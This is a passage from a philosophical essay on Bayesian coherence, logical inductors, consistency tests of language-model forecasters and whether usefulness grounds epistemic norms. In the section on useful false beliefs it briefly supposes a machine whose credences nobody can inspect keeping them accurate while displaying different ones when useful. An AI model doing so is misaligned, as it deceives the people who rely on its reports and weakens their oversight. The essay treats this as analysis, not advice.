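- *They are coherent in the limit.* If the final prices broke an axiom, a trader could repeat the corresponding Dutch book every day.
- *It learns patterns faster than it can prove them.* Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes much longer than the last. By day n, for large enough n, the inductor is almost sure that the nth output will be one of these, although confirming it may take far longer.
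- *It uses frequencies when it can't do better.* If distant digits of π are hard to predict, its credence that a given one is a 7 approaches 10%.

It can even handle a sentence such as "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". If traders could switch suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to adjust their orders gradually as the price changes, so that some price always balances them.

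A logical inductor also learns to trust its later credences more than its current ones, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists this trust among the inductor's main properties. This matters for self-improvement because a limited reasoner changes its credences just by thinking for longer, and if it regarded those changes as damage, it would have a reason to prevent them. But the inductor only assigns credences and doesn't make decisions, so the result doesn't show that it would keep its own design if it could choose another.

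The guarantees also do little to constrain a reasoner's beliefs on any particular day. A reasoner could be coherent in the limit and still be certain of two incompatible claims until it could check them. A logical inductor learns to avoid such conflicts, but Garrabrant and colleagues say the known bounds on how long this takes are poor, and they call their program "ultimately impractical". *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

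### An agent that tests promises

Oesterheld and colleagues apply similar ideas to decisions. Their agent faces a series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average.
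- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π and a sure payment of x, which varies. Following the hypothesis "take x and expect x" always yields the expected amount, so the agent can estimate less than x only finitely many times. Following "take the digit and expect slightly less than 0.5" also yields at least the expected amount on average, so the agent's estimate must end up at 0.5 or more. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must earn at least the larger of x and 0.5 on average. If it can't predict the digits, the only way to do this is to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above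 0.5, with ever rarer exceptions.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each choice. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the reward it promised, and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each gets a small regular allowance, so even a discredited one is tested again occasionally. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/n in round n, or about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. If it promises 0.7 and delivers 0.5 on average, it loses 0.2 per test, so its allowance covers only about 37 tests.

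Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers, though slightly more is enough. If one option always guarantees some payoff, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. So nobody can keep taking its money forever, which is the protection coherence was meant to provide in the Dutch book argument.

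The agent can also handle a problem that a logically omniscient agent can't. One option pays 0.5, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice, and therefore what each option would pay, so it would always prefer the option it wasn't choosing. The bounded agent learns that taking the second option never pays, and takes the 0.5 almost every time.

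The conditions don't mention the axioms of probability. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version would imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors reach. So when computing power is limited, a norm based directly on achieving rewards doesn't automatically lead to coherent credences. But the theory has large gaps. Its agent considers only the current reward and may behave badly for any finite length of time.

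### Is the ideal a useful guide?

Results about ideal reasoning matter to an agent with limited computing power only if getting closer to the ideal helps the agent before it gets there. Richard Ngo doubts that it does in the post *Against strong bayesianism*. He objects to the view that perfect Bayesian reasoning is the ideal by which to understand all reasoning, including that of people and advanced AI, but he doesn't object to Bayesian statistics.

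Ngo compares the ideal Bayesian with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. If the table held the best action for every possible situation in the next million years, Blockhead would behave like a superintelligence without thinking. An ideal Bayesian that considered every computable hypothesis would have to simulate every possible universe. Ngo thinks this is also a different kind of activity from thinking, so studying it may teach us little about how limited minds work. He suspects the same is true of logical inductors, though he is less confident.

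Trying to imitate the ideal can make a person's reasoning worse. In a dialogue by Ngo, a character called Alice takes the advice to be more Bayesian literally. She proposes to ignore her old evidence, because an ideal Bayesian has already absorbed all of hers, and to stop testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, because an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from doing so. She also starts to worry about evil demons, because an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis. Her friend Bob has to appeal to common sense to rule out each step. Ngo concludes that people should judge useful habits, such as starting from base rates, one by one, without relying on proofs about ideal agents.

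One commenter replied with an analogy to the Carnot engine, the physicists' model of a perfectly efficient heat engine. Its equations don't by themselves make a car use less fuel, but engineers who understand the model can design better engines. Another commenter, while fixing a company's spelling checker, saw that the program was in effect combining a prior with evidence, and that two numbers in the calculation differed for no good reason. This led to the discovery that the test data overlapped with the training data. A third noted that Kneser–Ney smoothing, a rule of thumb for predicting words, can be seen as an approximation to a full Bayesian model.

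These replies show that the theory can help someone who already knows which of its demands to ignore, but not that every step towards the ideal is an improvement. Each of Alice's proposals copies one feature of an ideal Bayesian without the other features that make that one harmless. Similarly, correcting one of several non-Bayesian habits can leave an agent worse off. A self-improving machine would have the same difficulty unless it could tell good steps from bad ones in some other way, such as by measuring its results.

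### Forecasts that contradict each other

Language models are real examples of reasoners with limited computing power. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested the coherence of eight of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They asked each model about logically related events in separate questions, then applied ten checks to its answers. One check was whether the model's credences in an event and its negation added up to 1. Another was whether its credence in P times its credence in Q given P equalled its credence in "P and Q".

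They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker who used the model's credences as prices. For an event and its negation with credences p and q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation score about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues used for failing a check. The woman with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would score about 0.04. Errors near 0 and 1 count for more. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so they also miss 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057.

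Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all with known answers. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little information.

A forecaster that answered 0.5 to everything would pass seven of the ten checks without knowing anything. It would fail the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. This may help explain why that check is more informative. The correlation also doesn't show that consistency makes forecasts accurate, because more capable models may be better at both.

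Paleka and colleagues tested this by building a program that adjusts a model's forecasts until they agree with its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program targeted, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. This is compatible with Joyce's theorem, which concerns total error. A forecaster can make her credences agree without finding out which of them was wrong. Moving the woman's credences from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers her total error, but it increases her error about rain if it rains.

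### Fewer circular preferences

Larger models seem to have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, because a model might favour whichever option came first, and then tried to fit the answers by assigning each outcome a utility plus some random variation.

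They also estimated how often a model's preferences among three outcomes were circular. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three. The rate fell sharply as models grew, to less than 1% for the largest. Larger models also had firmer preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness.

That last finding is hard to interpret because the forced choice might hide the gaps that Thornley describes. Even a low rate of cycles can mean many cycles, since 500 outcomes form over 20 million sets of three, and 1% of those is about 200,000. The finding also supports only part of the claim that AI models are becoming Bayesian agents, because a consistent ranking of outcomes contains no credences. And a model may choose differently in a questionnaire than when it has a task to carry out.

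### Errors on long tasks

A different kind of inconsistency matters on long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. This differs from violating the probability axioms. A model that always answered 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain would break the axioms but have no variance.

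The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of the errors on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The same was true of longer attempts compared with shorter ones at the same question, although both were about equally accurate.

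The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned what the target was before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

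*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure says little about how dangerous or how capable a model is. An almost perfect model can have high error-incoherence, while a rock, which always does the same thing, has none. The arithmetic for a single programming test bears this out. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure squared distance from 1:

| Chance of passing | Total error | Error from bias | Error from variance | Error-incoherence |
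|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For one test, error-incoherence equals the chance of passing, so a model that improves will look more incoherent. This makes comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret. It can't explain the results on longer tasks, though, because models were no more accurate on those.

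The same critic says that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that we can't infer how a superintelligence would behave from results on small models. In a reply, the researchers' side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term.

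*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about length. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the questions would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies.

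Hägele and colleagues also found that when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Each additional answer therefore helps less. If a model's total error is 0.5, half of it from variance, averaging four answers reduces the error to about 0.31, but averaging sixteen only reduces it to about 0.27. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next. An agent that could choose how much computation to use on consistency would therefore stop well before its errors became perfectly systematic.

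### Training is not self-modification

Developers can push a model towards Bayesian updating without teaching it Bayes' theorem. Suppose they train a network to predict the tosses of many coins, whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and score its predictions with the logarithmic score. Because that score is proper, the network gets the best average result by making the same predictions as a conditionalizer whose prior matches that spread. After three heads in four tosses, its credence in another head should be 2/3. Earlier experiments found that trained networks can come close to such Bayes-optimal predictions.

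The developers' choice of coins determines the prior. If half the training coins had a 0.5 chance of heads and the other half had a 0.7 chance, the best prediction after the same four tosses would be about 0.62. A network might also predict familiar sequences correctly without having learned a method that works on others. Similarly, the adjusted forecasts in Paleka and colleagues' experiment passed the checks that the program worked on but didn't improve on the other checks.

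In all these cases, people chose the data and the score, and an automatic procedure changed the network to improve its score. The network didn't examine its own reasoning and decide that a more coherent version would serve its goals better. Training is therefore closer to natural selection, or to breeding, than to the self-modification Omohundro had in mind, and the measurements bear on the attractor claim only indirectly. They can show that training for accurate predictions sometimes produces more Bayesian behaviour, but not that a system in charge of its own design would also become more Bayesian.

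In a more direct test, researchers would measure a system's inconsistencies, give it control over part of its own training or design, and see which inconsistencies it used resources to remove. Omohundro predicts that the system would look for faults that had never caused it any loss, whereas Bales would expect it to leave most of those alone.

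## Whether usefulness can give epistemic norms their authority

A machine may serve its goals very well by leaving inconsistencies in its beliefs that would take too many resources to fix, but it may still not believe as it ought to. Epistemic instrumentalists judge how it ought to believe by usefulness too, while their critics think people ought to follow the evidence whatever they want.

### A film someone wants to see unspoiled

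The philosopher Thomas Kelly published the standard version of the critics' objection in 2003. In his example, he hasn't seen a film and doesn't want to know how it ends. If a reliable friend tells him that the hero dies, he has strong evidence for this, and so apparently a reason to believe it. But believing it serves none of his goals and frustrates his goal of not knowing the ending.

Some truths don't matter to Kelly. The seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) lists among his examples whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed and whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child. But if Kelly read in a good biography that Russell was right-handed, he would still have a reason to believe it. In *Online Papers*, a list of his work with abstracts, he calls the instrumentalist view "ultimately indefensible".

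Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- Everyone has a reason to believe in accord with the evidence.
- That reason is instrumental, meaning that it depends on the believer's ends.
- No instrumental reason applies to everyone.

Kelly rejects the second claim. Most instrumentalists have rejected the third, and Sharadin, who is an instrumentalist himself, rejects the first.

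The objection also applies to the Bayesian norms. The dying person is certain that she will never face a decision about the giant sequoias in Muir Woods. If someone tells her that there is an even number of them, conditionalization requires her to become more confident that the number is even. The arguments that following Bayesian norms leads to better decisions give her no reason to comply.

### Bribes and comforts

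Instrumentalism also seems to imply that we have reasons for belief where there should be none. Suppose a billionaire offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even. Hannon and Woodard give another case in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*. Alexei finds very good evidence that his wife is having an affair. He knows that if he believes it, he will treat her coldly and the marriage will end, which would destroy him. So he convinces himself that she is faithful. If a belief is rational whenever it serves the believer's ends, both beliefs could be rational.

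A common reply is that the $1,000 is a reason to get yourself to believe something, perhaps by hiring a hypnotist, and not a reason to believe it. Psychology gives this reply some support, since thinking about the money doesn't make the number of stars seem any more likely to be even. But the billionaire is paying for the belief, not for the visit to the hypnotist, so it is odd to count the offer as a reason only for the visit. And a machine that could write any credence into its own memory could adopt the belief for the money directly. If that would still be a bad way to form a credence, the reason can't be that it is impossible.

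Instrumentalists therefore face a trade-off. If only epistemic ends count, as on the views that Lockard calls intellectualist, the bribe is irrelevant, but Kelly's film becomes a harder case because he does not want to know the ending. If all ends count, instrumentalists can appeal to more of them in the film case, but the bribe and Alexei's marriage also count.

Even the intellectualist version allows some bribes. The billionaire could offer you ten years in a great library in return for one baseless belief about the stars. By accepting, you would gain far more true beliefs than you would lose, but the belief about the stars would still be baseless.

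### Does the truth always serve some end?

In *Epistemic normativity*, Kornblith (1993) accepts that epistemic norms depend on desires but argues that they still apply to everyone. As *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* explains, his argument works for any set of desires, even one that doesn't include a desire for truth, as long as the agent uses beliefs to weigh costs and benefits.

Sharadin gives the example of a buyer choosing between two toasters. She has to work out what would follow from buying each, decide how much she values those results and do some arithmetic. With accurate beliefs, she can tell which toaster serves her interests, whatever they are.

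Kornblith is arguing partly against the philosopher Stephen Stich. In *The Value of Truth*, Loewer (1993) describes Stich as challenging the common view that truth is the main norm for belief. Stich asks why someone who wants to be happy shouldn't prefer the beliefs that make him happy. Kornblith can answer that this person still has to find out which beliefs those are. If his way of finding out gives pleasant answers instead of accurate ones, he may pick beliefs that don't make him happy.

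This is a good argument that every agent needs some accurate beliefs, but not that each agent has a reason to believe each thing the evidence supports. Hannon and Woodard imagine a person who decides, without any evidence, that Central Park has 1,765,920 blades of grass. We would criticise her for it, but the mistake is very unlikely to affect anything she cares about.

Kornblith's defenders can say that any fact might turn out to matter. But a one-in-a-million chance that a fact will be worth $1,000 is worth a tenth of a cent. A bribe of one cent, or the slightest pleasure in believing otherwise, would outweigh an instrumental reason this weak. Yet Kelly's evidence about Russell's handedness could be as strong as his evidence about anything. So even if the possible uses of a truth always provide some reason to believe it, the strength of that reason depends on the stakes, while the strength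 of an epistemic reason seems to depend only on the evidence.

Another reply is that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who forms a belief about the blades of grass takes on the goal of getting it right. Kelly answers that a heart's aim is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has that goal. The reply also doesn't cover people who haven't formed a belief yet, although evidence seems to give them reasons too.

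### Many ends and one overgeneralisation

Willoughby thinks it would be astonishing if any tool were always useful, since even money is a liability in some revolutions, so he doesn't try to show that following the evidence always is. He relies instead on the great variety of goals that good beliefs serve, and first points out that ordinary versions of Kelly's case leave most of these goals in place. For example, if you tell the friend who spoiled the film that you don't believe him, he may feel distrusted or think less of you, which most people would rather avoid.

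Critics can respond by removing the other goals. In Willoughby's version, "Idealized Max" wants only to believe that a character in his favourite television series is still alive. Someone has just told him that the character dies. Willoughby accepts that Max has no epistemic reason to believe that the character dies, and tries to explain why most philosophers think otherwise. He argues that evidence gives reasons to nearly everyone nearly all the time, so people save effort by treating it as if it always did. This habit gives the wrong answer about Idealized Max, but nobody has ever had to deal with such a person, so the error has never caused a problem. Sharadin proposes a similar explanation.

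Willoughby also argues that the critics' view implies a strange coincidence. Everyone agrees that following the evidence is generally useful, and this alone would explain why people teach it, praise it and notice who fails at it. If following the evidence also has authority independent of its usefulness, people were lucky that a habit they acquired for practical reasons is also required on other grounds.

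The critics can reply that people sometimes learn something for its uses and later come to appreciate it for its own sake, as with mathematics. Still, their main evidence is a judgement about a creature quite unlike anyone they have met, and I. J. Good's or Brown's theorems would not support that judgement. Willoughby's explanation is at least as plausible.

It does make the norms' authority a matter of degree, because that authority depends on how many different ends an agent has. An agent with a single narrow goal would have fewer epistemic reasons than a person, just as the simulated animals with one task gained less from accurate perception than those with many. A claim about agents with "almost any goals" therefore has to be about agents with almost any *varied* set of goals, or with goals that require many different decisions.

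### Reasons for a rule and reasons in a case

Instrumentalists can also distinguish what a norm requires from why anyone should obey it. Côté-Bouchard, in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, separates two views that often share a name. On the first, the norms require people to take the means to their epistemic ends. On the second, the norms might require something different, such as following the evidence, but people have reason to obey them because, and as far as, obeying serves their ends. He compares this with law, which may apply to every adult without giving every adult a good reason to obey it.

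This helps with the bribe, because if the norm is to follow the evidence, you break it by believing that the number of stars is even, however much the billionaire pays you. The money can give you a reason to break the norm, but it can't make the belief epistemically rational. The same point lets an instrumentalist say that Kelly would violate a norm by refusing to believe his friend, though whether Kelly has a reason to care about the violation remains in dispute.

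An instrumentalist might say that he does, because following the evidence is a good general policy. Côté-Bouchard quotes Lockard's comparison with rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it fits rules that generally do the most good, even if the act itself does not. But Hannon and Woodard object that this fetishizes rules. If you have good grounds to think a usually reliable map will lead you astray today, its past reliability is no reason to follow it.

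The strength of this objection depends on how well an agent can recognise exceptions. Suppose that following the evidence gains her 1 on 990 of 1,000 occasions and loses her 5 on the other ten. Ignoring the evidence always brings 0.

| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Always follow the evidence | 940 |
| Ignore it on 100 occasions when it is unwelcome, including the ten | 900 |
| Ignore it only on the ten | 990 |

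If all she can tell is that the evidence is unwelcome, she does best by never making exceptions. Most people are probably in this position, since wanting to make an exception is a source of error. But an agent that could reliably pick out the ten cases would do better by breaking the rule in them, and the argument gives it no reason to follow the rule there. So the better an agent understands its own situation, the less reason the argument gives it to follow the general policy in a particular case.

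### What a community needs

The philosopher Michelle Dyke holds that the relevant goals are those of communities rather than individuals. Kelly may not care how the film ends, but he belongs to groups that depend on people believing what the evidence supports.

Hannon and Woodard develop a related view. Nobody can find out everything alone, so people must rely on what others tell them. They can do this safely only if others form beliefs responsibly, and there are many temptations not to, such as laziness and wishful thinking. Shared norms reduce this problem because people teach them to children, criticise those who break them and stop trusting those who break them repeatedly. On this account, Alexei's neighbours can criticise his belief about his wife even though it benefits him, because enforcing the norms would be useless if people could excuse themselves by pointing to their own interests.

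Willoughby objects that a community's goal doesn't give each member a reason to promote it. For example, someone in a community with sexist goals has no reason to pursue them. Hannon and Woodard largely avoid this objection because they don't claim that the individual always has a reason to comply. For them, a norm is in force when others can appropriately hold someone accountable for breaking it. This convincingly explains why people criticise Alexei, but it leaves open why Alexei should care, beyond the fact that his neighbours will think badly of him.

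In another social account, Stephen Grimm says that people must preserve anything that might help others with their goals, including true beliefs about trivial matters. The seminar handout objects that this would oblige you not to crumple up a scrap of paper in case someone needed it smooth.

The need for trustworthy testimony also supports a different norm from the one that Dutch books support. Hannon and Woodard quote Sinan Dogramaci's point that if people share rules, each can trust the others to draw the conclusions she would have drawn from their evidence. Coherence doesn't ensure this, because two coherent people with different priors can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A community that wanted to pool its beliefs would need similar priors as well. And if people only need to follow the same rules, rules that lead everyone to the same mistakes would also be acceptable.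 To exclude those, Hannon and Woodard have to appeal to people's need for true beliefs.

### Beliefs that help by being false

Some false beliefs may be useful regularly, which would make Alexei's case more than a curiosity. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who believes what he is saying has no lie to reveal through nervousness or a slip of the tongue.

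Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in two experiments, published in 2019, with nearly 700 people. After a difficult test, they told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. In private reports, these participants overestimated their performance more than the rest did. The experimenters also gave people partly random feedback about their results, and those whose confidence rose because of it became more persuasive. This is fairly strong evidence that overconfidence can help people persuade strangers in short conversations, though it doesn't show how much people later lose by acting on their overconfidence.

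In 2009, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection might have favoured because of their effects. They set aside cases in which a cautious policy would work as well as the false belief. For example, a prey animal that sees predators as closer than they are would do as well to judge the distance correctly and run away sooner. The only candidates that passed their tests were positive illusions, which are mildly inflated views of one's own qualities and prospects. The evidence includes studies that link unrealistic optimism about an illness with better health and longer life. These links are hard to interpret because people who are recovering well have more reason to be optimistic.

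In a 2011 paper on what he calls information hazards, Nick Bostrom listed ways in which true information can do harm, such as spoiling a story or making someone a target because she knows too much. These cases give people a reason to avoid evidence, as the umbrella buyer did when the stallholder charged more to anyone he saw reading the forecast. They don't give anyone a reason to misjudge evidence she already has. Kelly's wish to enjoy the film is a good reason to cover his ears, but not to ignore the ending once he has heard it.

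#### Separating belief from display

Trivers's explanation depends on the fact that human beings can't easily hide what they believe. A simple model illustrates how much this matters. A woman seeks funding for a project, and her evidence supports a credence of 0.5 that it will succeed. Her actual credence is y. She gains 0.3 times the confidence she displays, which is measured from 0 to 1. She loses c for each unit by which that confidence exceeds y, because pretending is tiring and people sometimes notice. She also loses (y − 0.5)²/2 by making worse decisions about the project.

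If c is 0.3 or more, she does best to display exactly what she believes and to believe 0.8. If c is lower, she should display full confidence and have a credence of 0.5 + c:

| Cost of pretending, c | Best credence | Gain from believing this instead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gain from error is c²/2, so an agent that found pretending three times as easy would gain only a ninth as much. An agent that could display anything without effort would gain nothing. Investors would also learn to discount the confidence of anyone who could pretend so easily, so displaying confidence would help less.

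If nobody can inspect a machine's credences, it can keep them accurate and display different ones when that is useful. If others can read them, it can't pretend, so it may have a reason to hold an inaccurate credence. Even an agent that was good at pretending would benefit from positive illusions if its effort or health depended on its expectations. If it could adjust its effort directly, it wouldn't need the illusion.

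An agent that chooses its own illusions also has to begin with accurate credences. The woman needs to know both the value of c and that 0.5 is the right credence before she can work out that 0.8 would be more profitable. Natural selection can produce useful errors without anyone making this calculation, but an agent that deliberately redesigns itself has to make it. It would also have to judge how long the illusion would remain useful, and its new credences would be a poor guide to that.

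### Judging a method by its results

All these comparisons rely on beliefs about what works. If asked why people should follow the evidence, an instrumentalist can point to the successes of those who did. But she knows about those successes through memory and testimony, and she has to assume that what worked before will keep working. A sceptic about learning from experience would reject that assumption, so the argument can't persuade him.

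The usual defence is that this kind of circularity is unavoidable, because anyone who assesses all her ways of forming beliefs must use some of them to do it. Rejecting a method because it supports itself would mean rejecting every method, including the reasoning behind the rejection.

Some methods fail the test of self-support, so it isn't empty either. In 1971 the philosopher David Lewis compared such a method to a consumer magazine that reviews consumer magazines and recommends one of its rivals. Nobody could fully trust that magazine. But a magazine's recommendation of itself is hardly a reason to buy it, since a bad magazine could do the same.

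An instrumentalist can also say that the norms get their authority from being useful, not from anyone's ability to prove that they are. Willoughby's comparison with a child playing chess supports this reply. The child wants to win, so he has a reason to castle early, even if he doesn't know that castling exists. In the same way, a person could have a reason to learn from experience because it works, even without a non-circular argument that it does. This answers the charge that the justification is circular, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether its own method is one of the good ones.

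### A coherent agent who expects reversals

Two forecasters start with a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow morning will be dry. Fay expects past patterns to continue, and Gil expects them to reverse. After each morning they calculate their credence that the next one will be dry:

- Fay: (dry mornings so far + 1) / (all mornings so far + 2)
- Gil: (wet mornings so far + 1) / (all mornings so far + 2)

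Fay's formula is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every morning is dry, their forecasts move as follows:

| Dry mornings in a row | Fay's credence in another | Gil's credence in another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gil is as coherent as Fay. His prior credence in any sequence of mornings is the product of his forecasts along it. For two dry mornings, this is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. These credences obey the probability axioms, and his later forecasts follow from them by conditionalization, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from him. Because he gives some credence to every possible sequence of a given length, his policies over that many mornings aren't dominated either. He even does better than Fay in some sequences. For example, he gives the sequence dry,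 wet, dry, wet a credence of 1/10, while she gives it 1/30.

Gil also approves of his own method. After eight dry mornings, he expects a squared error of 0.09 from his forecast of 0.1 and 0.73 from Fay's forecast of 0.9, so he would refuse to adopt her rule. Fay could point out that he has just been wrong eight times, but he has already counted those mornings as a reason to expect rain.

Suppose that 80% of mornings are dry, regardless of earlier weather. In the long run, Fay's forecast approaches 0.8 and Gil's approaches 0.2, so her average squared error approaches 0.16 and his approaches 0.52. If Gil ignored all his evidence and stayed at 0.5, his error would be only 0.25. With the utilities from the original umbrella example, Gil eventually carries an umbrella every day, for a utility of 7, while Fay leaves hers at home and averages 8. Gil also sells tickets for about $0.20 each that pay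 $1 if the morning is dry, and loses an average of $0.60 per ticket. This is not a Dutch book, because he would make money if it rained often enough.

So coherence, conditionalization and self-approval don't make an agent's beliefs actually useful. If an instrumentalist means actual usefulness, they can say that Gil ought to reason differently, but Gil can't discover this by his own standards. If they mean usefulness as judged by the agent's own credences, they have no grounds for criticizing him.

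### When evidence brings people together

Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. For many priors this is true. Let Ivan be a forecaster who begins as if he had already seen 50 dry mornings and 50 wet ones, and who otherwise reasons like Fay. If 80% of the mornings are dry, the three forecasts are:

| Mornings recorded | Fay | Ivan | Gil |
|---|---|---|---|
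| 10 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

Fay, Ivan and Gil all conditionalize on the same weather. Fay's and Ivan's credences move closer together, although Ivan's is still well below 0.8 after 100 mornings. Gil's credence moves away from both.

Suppose two people give a credence of 0 to exactly the same propositions, including propositions about the whole infinite future. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that each of them is certain that, if they receive the same evidence, their credences about what comes next will eventually converge. Fay and Ivan meet this condition. Fay and Gil both think that any finite run of weather is possible, but they fail the condition because Gil is certain that dry mornings will make up half of the total in the long run. Fay gives that a credence of 0, because she spreads her prior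 evenly over every proportion from 0 to 1.

A small initial doubt can greatly change later forecasts. Suppose Hana has a credence of 0.999 that Gil's forecasting rule is right and 0.001 that Fay's is. After four dry mornings, her credence in another dry morning is 0.18, nearly the same as Gil's. After six it is 0.44, and after eight it is 0.88. The probability of the eight-morning run is 1/9 under Fay's rule and 1/362,880 under Gil's, so the evidence favours Fay's rule by 40,320 to 1. After ten dry mornings, Hana's and Fay's credences in another agree to two decimal places.

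Hana's doubt would make her forecasts only very slightly worse if Gil's rule were right. But Gil can't use this as a reason to acquire the same doubt. He assigns zero credence to Fay's rule being right, so he expects the doubt to make his forecasts slightly worse, with no benefit to make up for it. Coherence doesn't require him to have the doubt, and he can't acquire it from evidence.

Evidence also can't separate hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far. Suppose someone thinks that the weather will either follow Fay's rule forever or follow it for 1,000 mornings and then switch to Gil's. If she starts with a credence of 0.9 in the switch, she will still have that credence after the 1,000th morning, and her forecasts until then will have been as good as Fay's. If that credence is a mistake, she will have no evidence of it until it starts to make her forecasts worse.

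Shared evidence can make people's beliefs diverge if they disagree about what it indicates. Suppose two people each have a credence of 0.5 that a policy works, and they read the same newspaper. One thinks it is right 80% of the time on such questions, and the other thinks it is wrong 80% of the time. Three independent reports that the policy works would raise the first reader's credence to about 0.98 and lower the second's to about 0.02. Their credences would converge if they could check the newspaper's reports against the facts, but on many political and moral questions nobody can do this quickly.

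Kelly describes psychological studies in which people who disagreed about a question, such as whether capital punishment deters crime, disagreed even more after seeing the same mixed evidence. They may have been reasoning badly, but the newspaper example shows that increased disagreement does not prove this by itself.

Kelly also argues that a body of evidence doesn't always single out one rational attitude. Someone can accept this and still think Gil's prior is unreasonable, since permitting several responses to the evidence doesn't mean permitting all of them. But excluding Gil requires a reason other than coherence. An objective Bayesian can propose a further norm, such as favouring hypotheses on which the future resembles the past. An instrumentalist can support that norm by pointing out that it has served its followers well, but Gil will take that record as evidence that the norm is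 about to fail.
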